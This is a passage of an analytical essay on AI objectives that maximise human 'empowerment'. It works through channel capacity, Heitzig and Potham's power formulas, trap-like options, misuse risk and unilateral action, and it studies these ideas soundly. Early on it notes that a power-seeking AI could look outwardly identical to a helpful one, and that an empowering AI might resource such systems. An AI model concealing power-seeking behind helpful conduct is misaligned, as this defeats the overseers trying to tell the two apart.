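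An advanced AI system would fit that definition at least as well as a person does. Under a broad reading, an AI designed to empower others would therefore have reason to give resources to other AI systems, whatever those systems were trying to do. It might even favour them, because a machine that can use far more options than a human would add more bits to total empowerment, just as a computer's influence over its own memory, measured in bits, far exceeds a person's influence over a room.

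Cannell's own argument implies that these recipients would be especially hard to screen. He holds that an AI seeking power for itself and one seeking to empower others would behave alike at first, since both need resources and knowledge, and that observers could not tell them apart by their words or deeds. He hopes developers could do so by studying their internal workings or testing them in simulated worlds. If he is right about the behaviour, an AI that counts other AI systems as recipients could empower the kind of power-seeking machine it was supposed to be an alternative to.

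Restricting the objective to humans removes that case, but the designer must then define a human. If the definition is too narrow, some people's losses won't count at all. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts when the objective covers very large populations. Cannell looks forward to people running their minds on computers, which would make the boundary even harder to draw. A commenter on his essay noted that a person distressed by someone else's helplessness can help them, avoid thinking about them, or stop regarding them as someone who matters. The commenter saw no obvious way to ensure that training an AI to care about others' power would produce the first response.

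### How much AI adds to a harmful plan

The practical danger depends on how much AI assistance adds to what a would-be attacker can do. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, this depends on what the attacker could do unaided, what the AI can do, and the outside access they have together, such as laboratory equipment or an internet connection. The paper doesn't quantify this relationship or assume that AI always makes people more capable. A novice may not know what to ask for, and an unreliable answer can waste months.

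Even a modest boost from AI could matter, because it applies to every attempt. Suppose that 1,000 people try to cause a catastrophe each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding alone. The yearly risk is then about 1%. If AI made each attempt ten times more likely to succeed, the risk would rise to about 9.5%. At a hundred times, it would be about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has reliable values for the number of attempts or the multiplier.

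Researchers have worked hardest to measure the multiplier in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) cites work in which leading language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. But these tests don't involve handling equipment, and much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. The tests also show what a model can produce when experts question it, whereas a beginner has to get the right advice from it over a long project and recognise when something has gone wrong.

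The paper therefore turned to a randomised controlled trial of novices' performance in dual-use synthetic biology, whose methods can serve both medicine and weapons. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. The paper describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. This kind of trial is well suited to estimating the multiplier because it measures what people can do with a model rather than how the model performs in an exam. But it covers models from mid-2025, which later systems have overtaken, and it tested only novices. A trained biologist with harmful intentions can do far more unaided, and AI could add more or less to her abilities than to a novice's. Developers also train today's assistants to refuse some dangerous requests, so a trial of them would not show what an AI would do if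 its whole purpose were to make people more capable.

### Whether other people's power keeps misuse in check

When a commenter suggested that Cannell's AI might produce people with no love for anyone else, Cannell agreed that naively maximising one individual's power "could be a tragic failure". He prefers to empower humanity broadly, though he leaves open how to combine everyone's power into one score. A defender of this version could say that it resembles human progress without AI, since people have grown steadily more powerful for centuries and are, on the whole, better off.

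But societies have grown powerful while restricting what people can do. They license some drugs and ban private ownership of many weapons, and each rule takes options away from someone. An AI that counted only the options lost would have reason to help people get round these rules. To avoid this, it would need to recognise that a weapons ban can leave everyone else with more power, which again requires predicting what people would do with the weapons.

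A more specific reply is that power held by many people lets them restrain one another. This does happen, but equal power isn't enough. The Cold War rivals had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak and never used them against each other. Bostrom reports the common view among nuclear strategists that this standoff became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. He then imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever attacked first could expect to survive, and fear alone might have started a war. For restraint to work, each side must be able to survive an attack, know whom to retaliate against, and care about retaliation. The apocalyptic residual by definition isn't deterred by retaliation, and a person who releases a pathogen anonymously can avoid being identified.

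People who mean well are easier to restrain, because they can agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its risks, and a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar restraint for anyone who could act alone, for example by holding a vote. In their model, a majority vote among five people does almost as well as perfect knowledge. They note that a vote confined to those able to act leaves out others who would bear the consequences. Voting also works only if the participants can find one another and will accept the result. This becomes harder as their number grows from a few laboratories to millions of people with capable AI assistants.

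Giving everyone the power to block an action creates the same problem in reverse. If any one of twenty people can stop a worthwhile project, it will go ahead only when all twenty judge it correctly. Bostrom and colleagues count some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as possible examples. Giving everyone more power, whether to act or to block, therefore doesn't reliably lead to good collective decisions.

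Another reply is that defensive power grows along with offensive power. If AI helps attackers design pathogens, it also helps others detect outbreaks and make vaccines. In the example with a 63% yearly risk, defences that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk to about 1%. But if the number of people with the option grew from 1,000 to a million, the risk would be back above 99.99%, and keeping it at 1% would require defences that stopped 99.999% of attempts. For some weapons there may be no such defence, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear explosions could be one of them. An AI that raised everybody's power would need to produce the defence before it spread the weapon, but an objective that simply totals people's options doesn't require that order.

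### What people lose when nobody trusts them

Individuals acting against the majority have also done a great deal of good. This is the main objection in the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, which cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that it is "not at all clear" whether the restraint they recommend would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought that nobody should publish them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among his peers.

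Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also think that people in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have offset this deference. They suspect that this deference has since weakened in science, where originality now wins prizes. These explanations are plausible, but they don't establish that today's balance is wrong.

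The arithmetic supports the essay too. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance per year of making a discovery that greatly helps everyone, the chance that at least one of them does is also 63%. An AI that refused to empower anyone would give up that chance. The case for caution rests on harms that later discoveries can't repair. Most mistakes leave time for others to correct them, but a cure can't make up for a catastrophe that kills the people it would have treated. This suggests that the main worry should be a fairly small set of extremely destructive capabilities, and it gives little reason to withhold education, money or ordinary tools. One of Cannell's commenters described every rule that makes people ask permission before acting as a kind of tax, because it stops them from quickly creating value that nobody else would.

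Withholding power from others also leaves it with whoever withholds it. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to prevent catastrophes like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance everywhere in the world. Anyone who controlled such a system would have far more power over other people than any bomb-maker, and a government or company that controlled the most capable AI could be in a similar position. Giving power to fewer recipients lowers the chance that one of them is untrustworthy, but it increases the damage that an untrustworthy one could do.

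Some people are more hopeful about concentrated power. They argue that competition for power corrupts people, and that rulers have mostly been cruel because they were greedy, afraid of rivals or badly informed. On this view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have nothing to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. They add that most people have some goodwill towards others, and that a secure ruler with honest advice and centuries to reflect might come to act on it.

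Such a ruler could indeed be generous while giving up little. But nobody has ever held that kind of power, so the argument extrapolates from how people behave in comfortable private lives. Whoever won control would also have come through the competition that is supposed to make people worse, and might make irreversible decisions before any improvement began. Nor does the argument support empowering everybody, because it assumes a ruler without rivals, while the case for checks and balances depends on having rivals. If a single secure ruler had a 0.1% chance each year of turning on everyone else, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%, and no one would have the power to intervene.

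## Why more options can be worse: trap-like options

An AI that gave power only to trustworthy people could still harm them, because some options damage whoever takes them. A trap-like option gives someone one more choice now, but its use permanently removes many of the choices that they or other people would have had later. For example, a bottle of poison on a kitchen shelf gives someone one more thing they could do, but drinking it would kill them and end all their later choices.

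Some people take such options by mistake, like a toddler who walks off the top of a staircase or a cook who picks up the wrong bottle. Others know that an option is bad for them and take it anyway, as many people do with addictive drugs. Sometimes the person makes no error, because the option benefits them and harms others. For example, a fisherman with a net big enough to empty a lake could retire on one catch, but nobody in his village could fish there again. Clear labels would help the cook, and locking drugs away might help someone addicted to them, but neither measure would stop the fisherman from emptying the lake.

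Whether an option is a trap is partly a matter of degree and can depend on who has it. For example, the same opioid can help one person manage pain in the week after surgery and ruin another person's life.

### Why an extra action never lowers channel capacity

Suppose a woman can reliably reach four outcomes, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If an AI then gives her a fifth action that always kills her, her empowerment rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

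No added action can lower this score, however terrible its result, because channel capacity is a maximum over all her ways of choosing. Write 𝒜 for the actions she already had and b for the new one. Take the way of choosing that gave the old maximum, and extend it by giving b a probability of zero. She then behaves exactly as before, so her choice carries exactly as much information as before. The new maximum ranges over this way of choosing and many others, so it can't be smaller:

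$$\max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}\cup\{b\}} I(A;S') \ \geq\ \max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}} I(A;S')$$

The argument holds whatever b does. It also holds at every planning horizon, because A can stand for a sequence of actions, and making an extra action available only adds sequences.

If b leads somewhere she couldn't go before, her capacity rises, and achieving the new maximum requires her to choose b some of the time. In the example, she would choose death one time in five. Even a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers would raise her score to about 2.02 bits, if the empty chambers left her in one of the four places she could already reach.

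A trap-like option raises a person's empowerment score only if it leads to an outcome she couldn't already reach. Sen (1987) observes in *Freedom of Choice* that a person ultimately has the option of ending her life, though not always of surviving a fatal illness. If death is already among her possible outcomes, a cliff edge gives her another way to reach it but doesn't raise the score. An addictive drug or an irreversible transfer of her life savings can raise it, because either can lead to states she couldn't reach before.

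The proof also assumes that the new action doesn't change the results of the old ones. This assumption can fail. For example, when a shop clerk learns the combination to the safe, robbers have a reason to threaten him, so he may no longer get home when he tries to walk there.

### What the trap costs along the predicted path

A designer can make traps costly by adding up a person's power over time, along the path that the AI expects her life to take. If she dies, all her later power is missing from the total. Suppose her power is E bits on each day she is alive, each day counts γ times as much as the one before, and the AI's model gives a chance q per day that she takes the lethal option. Her total is

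$$V = \frac{E}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

With γ at 0.99 and no lethal option, she has 2 bits a day and a total of 200. Adding the lethal option gives her 2.32 bits a day, and her total rises to 232 if the AI predicts that she will never take it. If the AI predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance per day that she takes it, her total is 211. The AI would therefore still provide the option, even though it expects a 31% chance that she will be dead within a year. The option lowers her total only if the predicted chance is above about 1 in 600 per day.

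With a longer horizon, the AI accepts less risk per day. Raising γ to 0.9999 extends the horizon from roughly 100 days to 27 years and lowers the limit on her daily risk of death to about 1 in 62,000. In both cases, the AI will accept about a 15% chance that she dies within the horizon, because the option adds 16% to her score on every day she survives, which offsets losing a similar share of her days.

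Effective empowerment gives a more sensible answer, because an option she rarely takes adds little to it. If she otherwise chooses evenly among her four outcomes, a lethal option that she takes one day in 1,000 adds about 0.009 bits a day. With γ at 0.99, the risk of death lowers her total from 200 to about 183, so the AI would withhold the option.

All these losses depend on the AI's estimate of q. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise that their robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it believes that the person will most probably not use them. An AI that models people as always acting sensibly towards their goals would predict that nobody who wants to live ever drinks poison, so it would estimate the loss from the bottle as nearly zero.

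The fisherman's net, like the bomb lesson, costs nothing unless the AI also counts the power of the people it would harm.

### Counting options

Economists and philosophers also debate whether every extra option is a gain. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, starting from three assumptions. The first is that all sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because they leave nothing to choose. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same one from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

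Each axiom sounds harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by number of options. Suppose the options are tea, coffee, milk and poison. Tea alone ties with milk alone, so tea and coffee tie with milk and coffee. Coffee alone ties with poison alone, so milk and coffee tie with milk and poison. Tea and coffee therefore offer exactly as much freedom as milk and poison. Larger sets also beat smaller ones. Tea and coffee beat tea alone, so tea, coffee and milk beat tea and milk. The same steps work for sets of any size.

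Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, notes that they presented it as a kind of impossibility result. When outcomes are certain, channel capacity ranks situations the same way as counting does, because log₂ k rises with k. An AI that maximises channel capacity in a predictable world therefore follows the counting rule.

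Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one causes the result. He first allowed for extra options that add nothing, then stopped requiring that a ranking stay the same when an option is removed from both sets. The only rankings left were counting, counting up to some cap, and treating all sets as equal. The trouble comes from assuming that all sets with one option are equally good, which makes having only poison as good as having only tea.

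Standard economics instead values a set of options by its best one. As Sen points out, this means a consumer who lost every option except the one she was going to choose would count as no worse off. He objects that having a choice may be valuable in itself. But neither approach ever treats an extra option as a loss, even when that option is poison, which adds one to the count and leaves the best option unchanged.

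Sen also objected to measuring freedom by counting options. In an example of his that Cote reports, someone who can already choose among several interesting lives gains the option of being beheaded at dawn. Sen held that this doesn't increase her freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu took up his point in 1998, proposing that an extra option should count only if some rational person could prefer it to the alternatives.

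This filter would remove an AI's reason to offer executions, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to prevent one, because adding or removing a dreadful option doesn't change the score. For the same reason, a robot would be indifferent to whether a staircase had a gate. The filter would also let many traps through. A rational person in severe pain could prefer an opioid to the alternatives, and the fisherman could rationally prefer the big net.

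The filter also requires some view of what people could reasonably want, which a goal-agnostic AI tries to do without. In Foster's rankings for someone who doesn't yet know what she will prefer, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might turn out to have. If she has only one possible preference, only her best option matters. If she might have any conceivable preference, one set reliably beats another only when it contains all the other's options, and the natural way to rank the remaining pairs is to count their options. So the fewer goals an AI rules out, the closer it comes to counting poison as equal to tea.

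Cote holds instead that the quality of someone's options affects how valuable her freedom is, not how much of it she has. If so, an AI that maximised the amount of freedom would have the wrong objective.

### "You don't have to take it"

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin concluded that more choice is not necessarily better. He rejected the argument, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that an extra option makes people who want it better off and leaves everyone else no worse off, because they can ignore it. A defender of counting can make the same argument, which corresponds to the step in the capacity proof that gives the new action a probability of zero.

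*Do we have too much choice* lists Dworkin among several theorists who hold, or seem to assume, that societies should expand choice only to a level close to what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. They typically argue that further choice improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy, and some worry that it makes people worse off.

The reply works only if the person with the options makes the choice herself and chooses well. Suppose four outcomes are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to her, and someone adds a fifth worth −100. If she always picks her favourite, she gets 10 either way. Foster considers what happens when someone or something else picks. If chance picks, her average drops from 7 to −14.4. If a mortal enemy picks the worst outcome for her, she goes from 4 to −100. Most people choose for themselves most of the time, but they sometimes make mistakes, and a fraudster who has their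 passwords can choose for them. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with noticing that Pattanaik and Xu assume an undesirable option can never come about by accident.

Temptation is harder to fit into this account, because the person who gives in is still choosing. Cote uses the term "weakness of will" in a standard sense, to mean intentionally acting on a strong urge against one's better judgement, as when a smoker who has decided to quit reaches for another cigarette. Earlier measures of freedom treat an option as either available or unavailable. Cote instead gives each option a degree of accessibility, so an option counts for less if a person could take it only by resisting a strong urge.

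This means an extra option can reduce freedom. Suppose a recovering addict has four ways to spend her evening, all fully accessible, for a total of 4. If somebody leaves heroin in her flat, that fifth option is also fully accessible, but each of the other four might become only half as accessible. Her total would then fall to 3, even though she has more options.

Heitzig and Potham build ordinary mistakes into their measure of power, with the result that a menu can be too long. Suppose a shopper is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any one of the others. For each item she might want, their formula takes her chance of getting it and, at the setting they favour, squares it. It then adds up the results and takes the logarithm. Leaving aside any discount for delay, her power on menus of different lengths is:

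| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |

A list of 19 items is best for this shopper, and she has less power with 100 items than with four. A robot that maximised her channel capacity would keep adding items beyond 19.

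However, adding a trap-like option doesn't automatically lower their measure. If the robot adds a bottle of poison to the four items, her chance of getting what she wants falls to 83%, and whenever she wants something else she has about a 4% chance of taking the poison by mistake. Her present power still rises from 1.60 to 1.80 bits, because the robot's list of possible goals covers every state, including her death. If the list left that goal out, her power would fall to 1.47 bits. With the full list, only the future power she would lose protects her, and the robot has to predict her mistake to count that loss.

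### Fences, drugs and electrical sockets

In an online exchange, a critic raised a practical version of this problem with Cannell, pointing out that people often give up options for safety. They put fences by staircases, although a fence stops anyone from jumping down. They restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets so that nobody can touch a high-voltage wire. The critic agreed that such limits can be excessive, but thought that removing them all would probably make the world much worse.

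Cannell answered that the critic was not modelling long-term empowerment correctly, and that these limits can increase it. A fall that kills or disables someone takes away far more choice than a fence does. Committing in advance not to use an addictive drug protects the choices that addiction would take away.

If empowerment means channel capacity, this answer fails at any horizon, because the proof covers a lifetime of actions as well as a single one. A child beside an unfenced staircase can do everything a child behind a fence can do, since she could stay away from the edge. The fence raises her empowerment score only if the AI expects that she might fall.

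The critic then replied that perfectly rational people wouldn't make simple, avoidable mistakes, so an AI that modelled people that way would see no need to protect them. The AI would need a model of human irrationality, and the critic considered building one an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what people really want. For example, a dieter who eats a cream puff may want to keep to her diet but have a weak will, or she may have decided that the diet isn't worth it, and her behaviour fits both explanations.

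Cannell said that the AI doesn't need such a model and that building one is generally a mistake. He described a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. An AI that calculated her empowerment from her limited understanding would get the wrong answer. If it used its own better model of the world, it would foresee the accident and put up the fence.

Cannell is largely right about fences and sockets. An insurer can estimate how many children will fall down stairs without a theory of rationality, and an AI could do the same. Hardly anyone falls on purpose, so the AI doesn't need to work out what the child wanted. But it does have to predict what she will do, so its better model of the world must include her tendency to make mistakes. Cannell claimed more than he shows, which is that the AI can often manage without explaining those mistakes.

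The critic's objection is stronger for drugs. An AI could predict how many users will become addicted and subtract the power they would lose. The same calculation for people who take up mountaineering might show a similar loss, although many of them understand and accept the risk. To treat the addict and the mountaineer differently, the AI would have to know which of them is acting against her own judgement, and predicting their behaviour isn't enough to tell. Cannell's example avoids this difficulty because few people think a small child should decide about the fence. With an adult, it also matters who has the right to remove the option.

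In the same discussion, Cannell accepted that an AI that empowered humanity could lead to a worse future than a perfectly aligned AI in charge, because people might misuse their power by mistake. He didn't think this would be so bad, partly because empowering people would probably include helping them foresee consequences. For example, an AI could teach the child to use the stairs safely, so that she keeps the option but is less likely to fall. Teaching works best against mistakes, so it would help less with most smokers, who already know what cigarettes do, or with the fisherman, who knows what his net will do to the lake.

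## An objective that weighs misuse, inequality and human error

An AI that puts up a fence has to predict that somebody might fall, and one that withholds a dangerous net has to consider the people who depend on the lake. Heitzig and Potham try to build both considerations into one objective. They first measure each person's power, using a model of how fallible people behave. They then combine everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least, and add up the results over time. Heitzig and Potham (2025) presented a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later, they revised the formulas and proved more of them.

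### One person's power

The basic quantity is again goal-attainment capability C, the probability that a person h in situation s would attain a goal g if she wanted it, multiplied by a discount factor γ_h for each step of delay. If the resident of the flat is certain to reach the kitchen in two steps and γ_h is 0.9, her capability for that goal is 0.81.

Heitzig and Potham justify each formula with axioms, which are conditions they think any acceptable measure should meet. The main conditions for C are that it equals 0 exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, equals 1 only when she has attained it, and otherwise depends in a consistent way on her capability in the situations that might come next. Many formulas meet these conditions, so Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

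A person's individual power I combines her capabilities for all the goals on the robot's list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The axioms constrain this shape much more tightly. Delay invariance requires that slowing every goal by the same factor never changes which of two situations gives her more power, and this forces the exponent ζ. Composition additivity requires her power in two unrelated activities to add up, which forces the logarithm. If she can choose among eight outcomes in one activity (3 bits) and four in another (2 bits), she has 32 combinations, which is 5 bits.

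Reliability preference is the axiom that a person's power rises when she becomes better at a goal she can already attain fairly reliably and worse by the same amount at one she can't. It requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose she can choose between two lottery tickets, each with an even chance of one of two prizes, and all four prizes are different. She can get any given prize with probability ½. With ζ = 1 she would have 1 bit, the same as someone who picks between two certain prizes. With ζ = 2 she has 4 × ¼ = 1 effective option, which is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes that she can't influence has −log₂ k bits.

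When events unfold over many steps, the formula can overstate a person's power, because C depends on how likely a goal is to come about, whether or not the person had anything to do with it. If a passenger is on a train that she can neither stop nor leave, and her possible goals are to be at each of eight stations, including the present one, she will attain all of them. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the formula gives her about 2.9 bits of power, although she has no influence and her channel capacity is zero. In their first version, Heitzig and Potham suggested choosing the goals so that each possible history of the world fulfils exactly one of them. The train journey would then fulfil one goal and give the passenger 0 bits. The later version requires only that every situation fulfil at least one goal, so the problem remains.

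### Why the powerful hardly count

The robot combines everybody's power at a given moment into the present aggregate P:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum. We can call this term her shortfall, because it shrinks towards zero as her power grows. With ξ = 1, someone who can reliably attain any one of n goals has a shortfall of 1/n. The shortfall is 1 for a person with no choice and 1/4 for a person with 2 bits of power.

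Suppose two neighbours have 2 bits each, so that P is 1 bit. If the robot raises one of them to 10 bits, P rises to 1.99, and even unlimited power for her would not bring it to 2. Giving each neighbour one extra bit would raise P to exactly 2. When ξ is 1, P cannot exceed the power of the least powerful person, so the robot soon has little reason to help the strongest person further. An extra bit for someone with 1 bit reduces the sum 512 times as much as an extra bit for someone with 10.

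The "disempowerment focus" axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. Delay invariance then narrows the possible formulas to a few, and adding either of two further axioms leaves only the formula above. The first, inequality aversion, requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. The second, limited trade-off, requires some losses to be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Heitzig and Potham accept that these demands may seem extreme, and defend them with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights.

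The trade-offs are less drastic for small changes. According to the first version, when ξ is 1 and people have many options, taking one option from someone can be offset by giving two to a person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many.

Corollary 4.1 concerns a person's last bit, the difference between one yes-or-no choice and none. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who started with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, which the first version recommended for this purpose, k can be at most 1, so the protection fails once two others can gain. For example, three people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1.5. If the robot takes the last choice from one of them and raises the other two to 3 bits, the total falls to 1.25, so P improves.

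A designer can protect people against larger groups by increasing ξ. A value of 10 protects one person's last bit from the gains of up to 1,023 others, and protecting it from everyone else in a world of eight billion takes a value of about 33. At that setting, one person with no choice has as large a shortfall as more than eight billion people with one yes-or-no choice each have combined. A robot would then put nearly all its effort into helping the people with no choices. The axioms don't determine how large ξ should be, so someone has to choose it on moral grounds.

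The formula also assumes a fixed list of people, which doesn't include the robot. Each person on the list adds a shortfall, so P rises if somebody is removed from it. When two neighbours have 2 bits each and one of them dies, P falls from 1 bit to about −0.32 if the dead neighbour stays on the list with 0 bits. If the designer removes him, P rises to 2. Births cause the opposite problem, because each new person with limited power lowers P. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind but don't work out a solution.

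### Later power, uncertainty and a robot that doesn't always pick the best

The robot's long-term score L adds up the aggregate over all future moments:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\; 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the present moment t and every later moment u. The robot's own discount factor is γ_r, and the average is over the futures that its model predicts. As with P, a smaller sum gives a higher score.

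The setting η controls how strongly the robot prefers power to stay level over time. Suppose one person could have 2 bits today and 2 tomorrow, or 1 bit today and 3 tomorrow. Both paths add up to 4 bits, but with η and ξ both equal to 1 and no discounting, the level path has a total shortfall of 0.5 and the uneven one 0.625, so the robot prefers the level path. Larger values of the setting ρ make the robot more averse to an unpredictable future, and ρ = 1 lets it calculate L one step at a time.

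The axioms for L again include delay invariance, but they would also allow a plain average of bits or a formula that rewards unevenness. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious form because they want the robot to avoid sharp losses. They also combine people's power at each moment before combining the results over time, so the robot is indifferent between two people taking turns at having less power and one of them always having less. An appendix to the later paper offers the opposite order, adding up each person's power over her lifetime first, which favours taking turns if ξ is large enough.

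The last formula determines what the robot does. Heitzig and Potham mention using L as a limit on an AI with some other task, but they mainly analyse a robot that pursues L directly. They don't let it always choose the action with the highest score. Its probability of taking action a is instead proportional to

$$2^{\,\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}, \qquad Q_r(s,a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

Q_r is the score the robot expects after an action. The robot chooses by soft maximisation, and β_r sets how strongly it favours actions with higher scores. If β_r is 5 and one action scores one bit higher than another, the robot is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to take it.

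The reason for this restraint is that the score may be wrong. In a talk also titled *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig said a robot that fully maximised the score would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its model of the world and this definition of power. An action may look far better than all the others only because of an error in one of these. Such errors have less influence on a robot that sometimes takes the second-best action.

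But soft maximisation also makes the robot sometimes choose actions that it correctly rates as worse. If the best action competes with 100 others that each score one bit lower, a robot with β_r = 5 picks one of the worse actions about three times in four. A higher β_r reduces these mistakes but makes the robot rely more on its model. Soft maximisation also gives little protection against a single large error. If the model overrates a harmful action by 3 bits, the robot is about 33,000 times as likely to take it as a correctly rated action with the same true score. A designer worried about catastrophic actions would probably want to rule them out separately.

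### Helping people who make mistakes

The shopper who did best with a menu of 19 items is one case of a general rule. Heitzig and Potham prove it for someone who chooses among k options, each leading to a different goal. Write β for how reliably she picks the one she wants. She is then e^β times as likely to pick it as any particular alternative, and the menu that gives her most power has about

$$k^{*} \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

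options. With β = 2 and ζ = 2 this comes to 6.4, and the best whole number is 6. She then gets what she wants 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits. With two options she would get it 88% of the time but have only 0.63 bits, because most of the goals would be missing from the menu. With 20 options she would get it 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. If ζ were 3, giving reliability more weight, the best menu would have three options.

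The rule applies when the robot shows all the options at once. Suppose it offers the same person 36 items. In one long list, they give her 0.13 bits. If the robot arranges them in six groups of six and she chooses equally reliably at each stage, they give her 2.19 bits, less a small discount for the extra step. So the objective gives a robot a reason to organise people's choices, not just to shorten the list. Maximising channel capacity wouldn't, because capacity is the same for both arrangements.

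Mistakes also give the robot a reason to check before it acts. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when asked. The robot can ask her to confirm her answer one or more times, starting again if her answers differ. With a discount factor of 0.99, her capability for the task she wants is 89.1% if the robot obeys at once, 96.4% if it asks her to confirm once, and 95.8% if it asks her to confirm twice. One confirmation is best because further checks would catch only a few more errors, while adding delays and more false alarms, when she slips while confirming a correct command.

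The best number of confirmations is sensitive to the details of the calculation. In the first version of the same example, two confirmations were best because the delay of the first round of questions was left out. The calculation also assumes that the robot ignores her later power. If the robot valued that power, it would ask more often, since she keeps her choice for longer while it waits. This could have brought back the hovering copilot, but C is an estimate of what she would attain given how the robot will actually behave, so a robot that never carried out her orders would leave her unable to attain either goal.

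A robot can also raise someone's power by telling her what it will do. The first version illustrates this with a robot that has two buttons and can perform task A or task B. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a perfectly rational person can get whichever task she wants, which gives her 1 bit of power. If it ignores the buttons and does A, the outcome is certain and she has 0 bits. If it assigns a task to each button but doesn't tell her which is which, she has to guess. Each task is then only 50% attainable, and with ζ = 2 she has −1 bit, which is less than she has when the robot ignores the buttons.

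The later paper proves a more general result for a fully maximising robot and one perfectly rational person. If the robot can bind itself to a plan in advance, it does at least as well by committing to whatever it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan around it. The first version got a similar result by having the robot assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. In that version, Heitzig and Potham said they meant this assumption to encourage commitments, not to be realistic. In both versions the commitment is binding. A promise the robot could break later would be worth less, and its designers would have to find a way to enforce it.

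### How much misuse the robot would risk

We can use Heitzig and Potham's formulas to check, in a simple case, whether their robot would be wary of giving people the means to harm themselves, and warier still of giving them the means to harm others. Heitzig and Potham do not prove either claim.

Set ξ, η and ρ to 1 and γ_r to 0.9. The robot then tries to minimise everyone's total shortfall over time, with each step counting for 90% as much as the step before. Suppose that a person can reliably attain four safe outcomes at every step, and the robot can permanently offer her a fifth that is a trap. If she ever uses it, she has 0 bits from then on. Her shortfall is 1/4 without the option, 1/5 while she has it and leaves it alone, and 1 after she uses it. If the chance that she uses it at each step is q, offering it pays only when

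$$q \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{c_0 - c_1}{c_2 - c_0}$$

where c₀ is the total shortfall per step without the option, c₁ the total while the option is available but unused, and c₂ the total after its use. The numbers give

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.25-0.20}{1-0.25}\approx 0.74\%$$

So the robot would offer the trap if it expected her to use it less than about once in 135 steps. With γ_r at 0.99, it would look further ahead, and the limit would fall to about 1 in 1,500 per step. With the same trap and discount, a robot that maximised the total of her channel capacity would accept a risk of about 1 in 600 per step. A robot with the new objective is therefore more cautious, but it would still accept up to about a 6.5% chance that she will be in the trap within 100 steps, in return for giving her a fifth option.

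Now suppose the option instead lets her permanently reduce other people to 0 bits. They have four outcomes each to begin with, and she keeps all five of hers after using it. With γ_r back at 0.9 and one victim, c₀ is 0.5, c₁ is 0.45 and c₂ is 1.2, so the limit is 0.79%. With 100 victims, it is about 0.007%. The table gives these limits and some variations:

| Person who receives the option | What its use does | Highest acceptable chance of use per step |
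|---|---|---|
| Has 4 safe outcomes | Traps herself | 0.74% |
| Has 4 safe outcomes | Reduces 1 other person to 0 bits | 0.79% |
| Has 4 safe outcomes | Reduces 2 others to 0 bits | 0.38% |
| Has 4 safe outcomes | Reduces 100 others to 0 bits | 0.007% |
| Has 16 safe outcomes | Reduces 100 others to 0 bits | 0.0005% |
| Has 1 outcome | Reduces 100 others to 0 bits | 0.075% |

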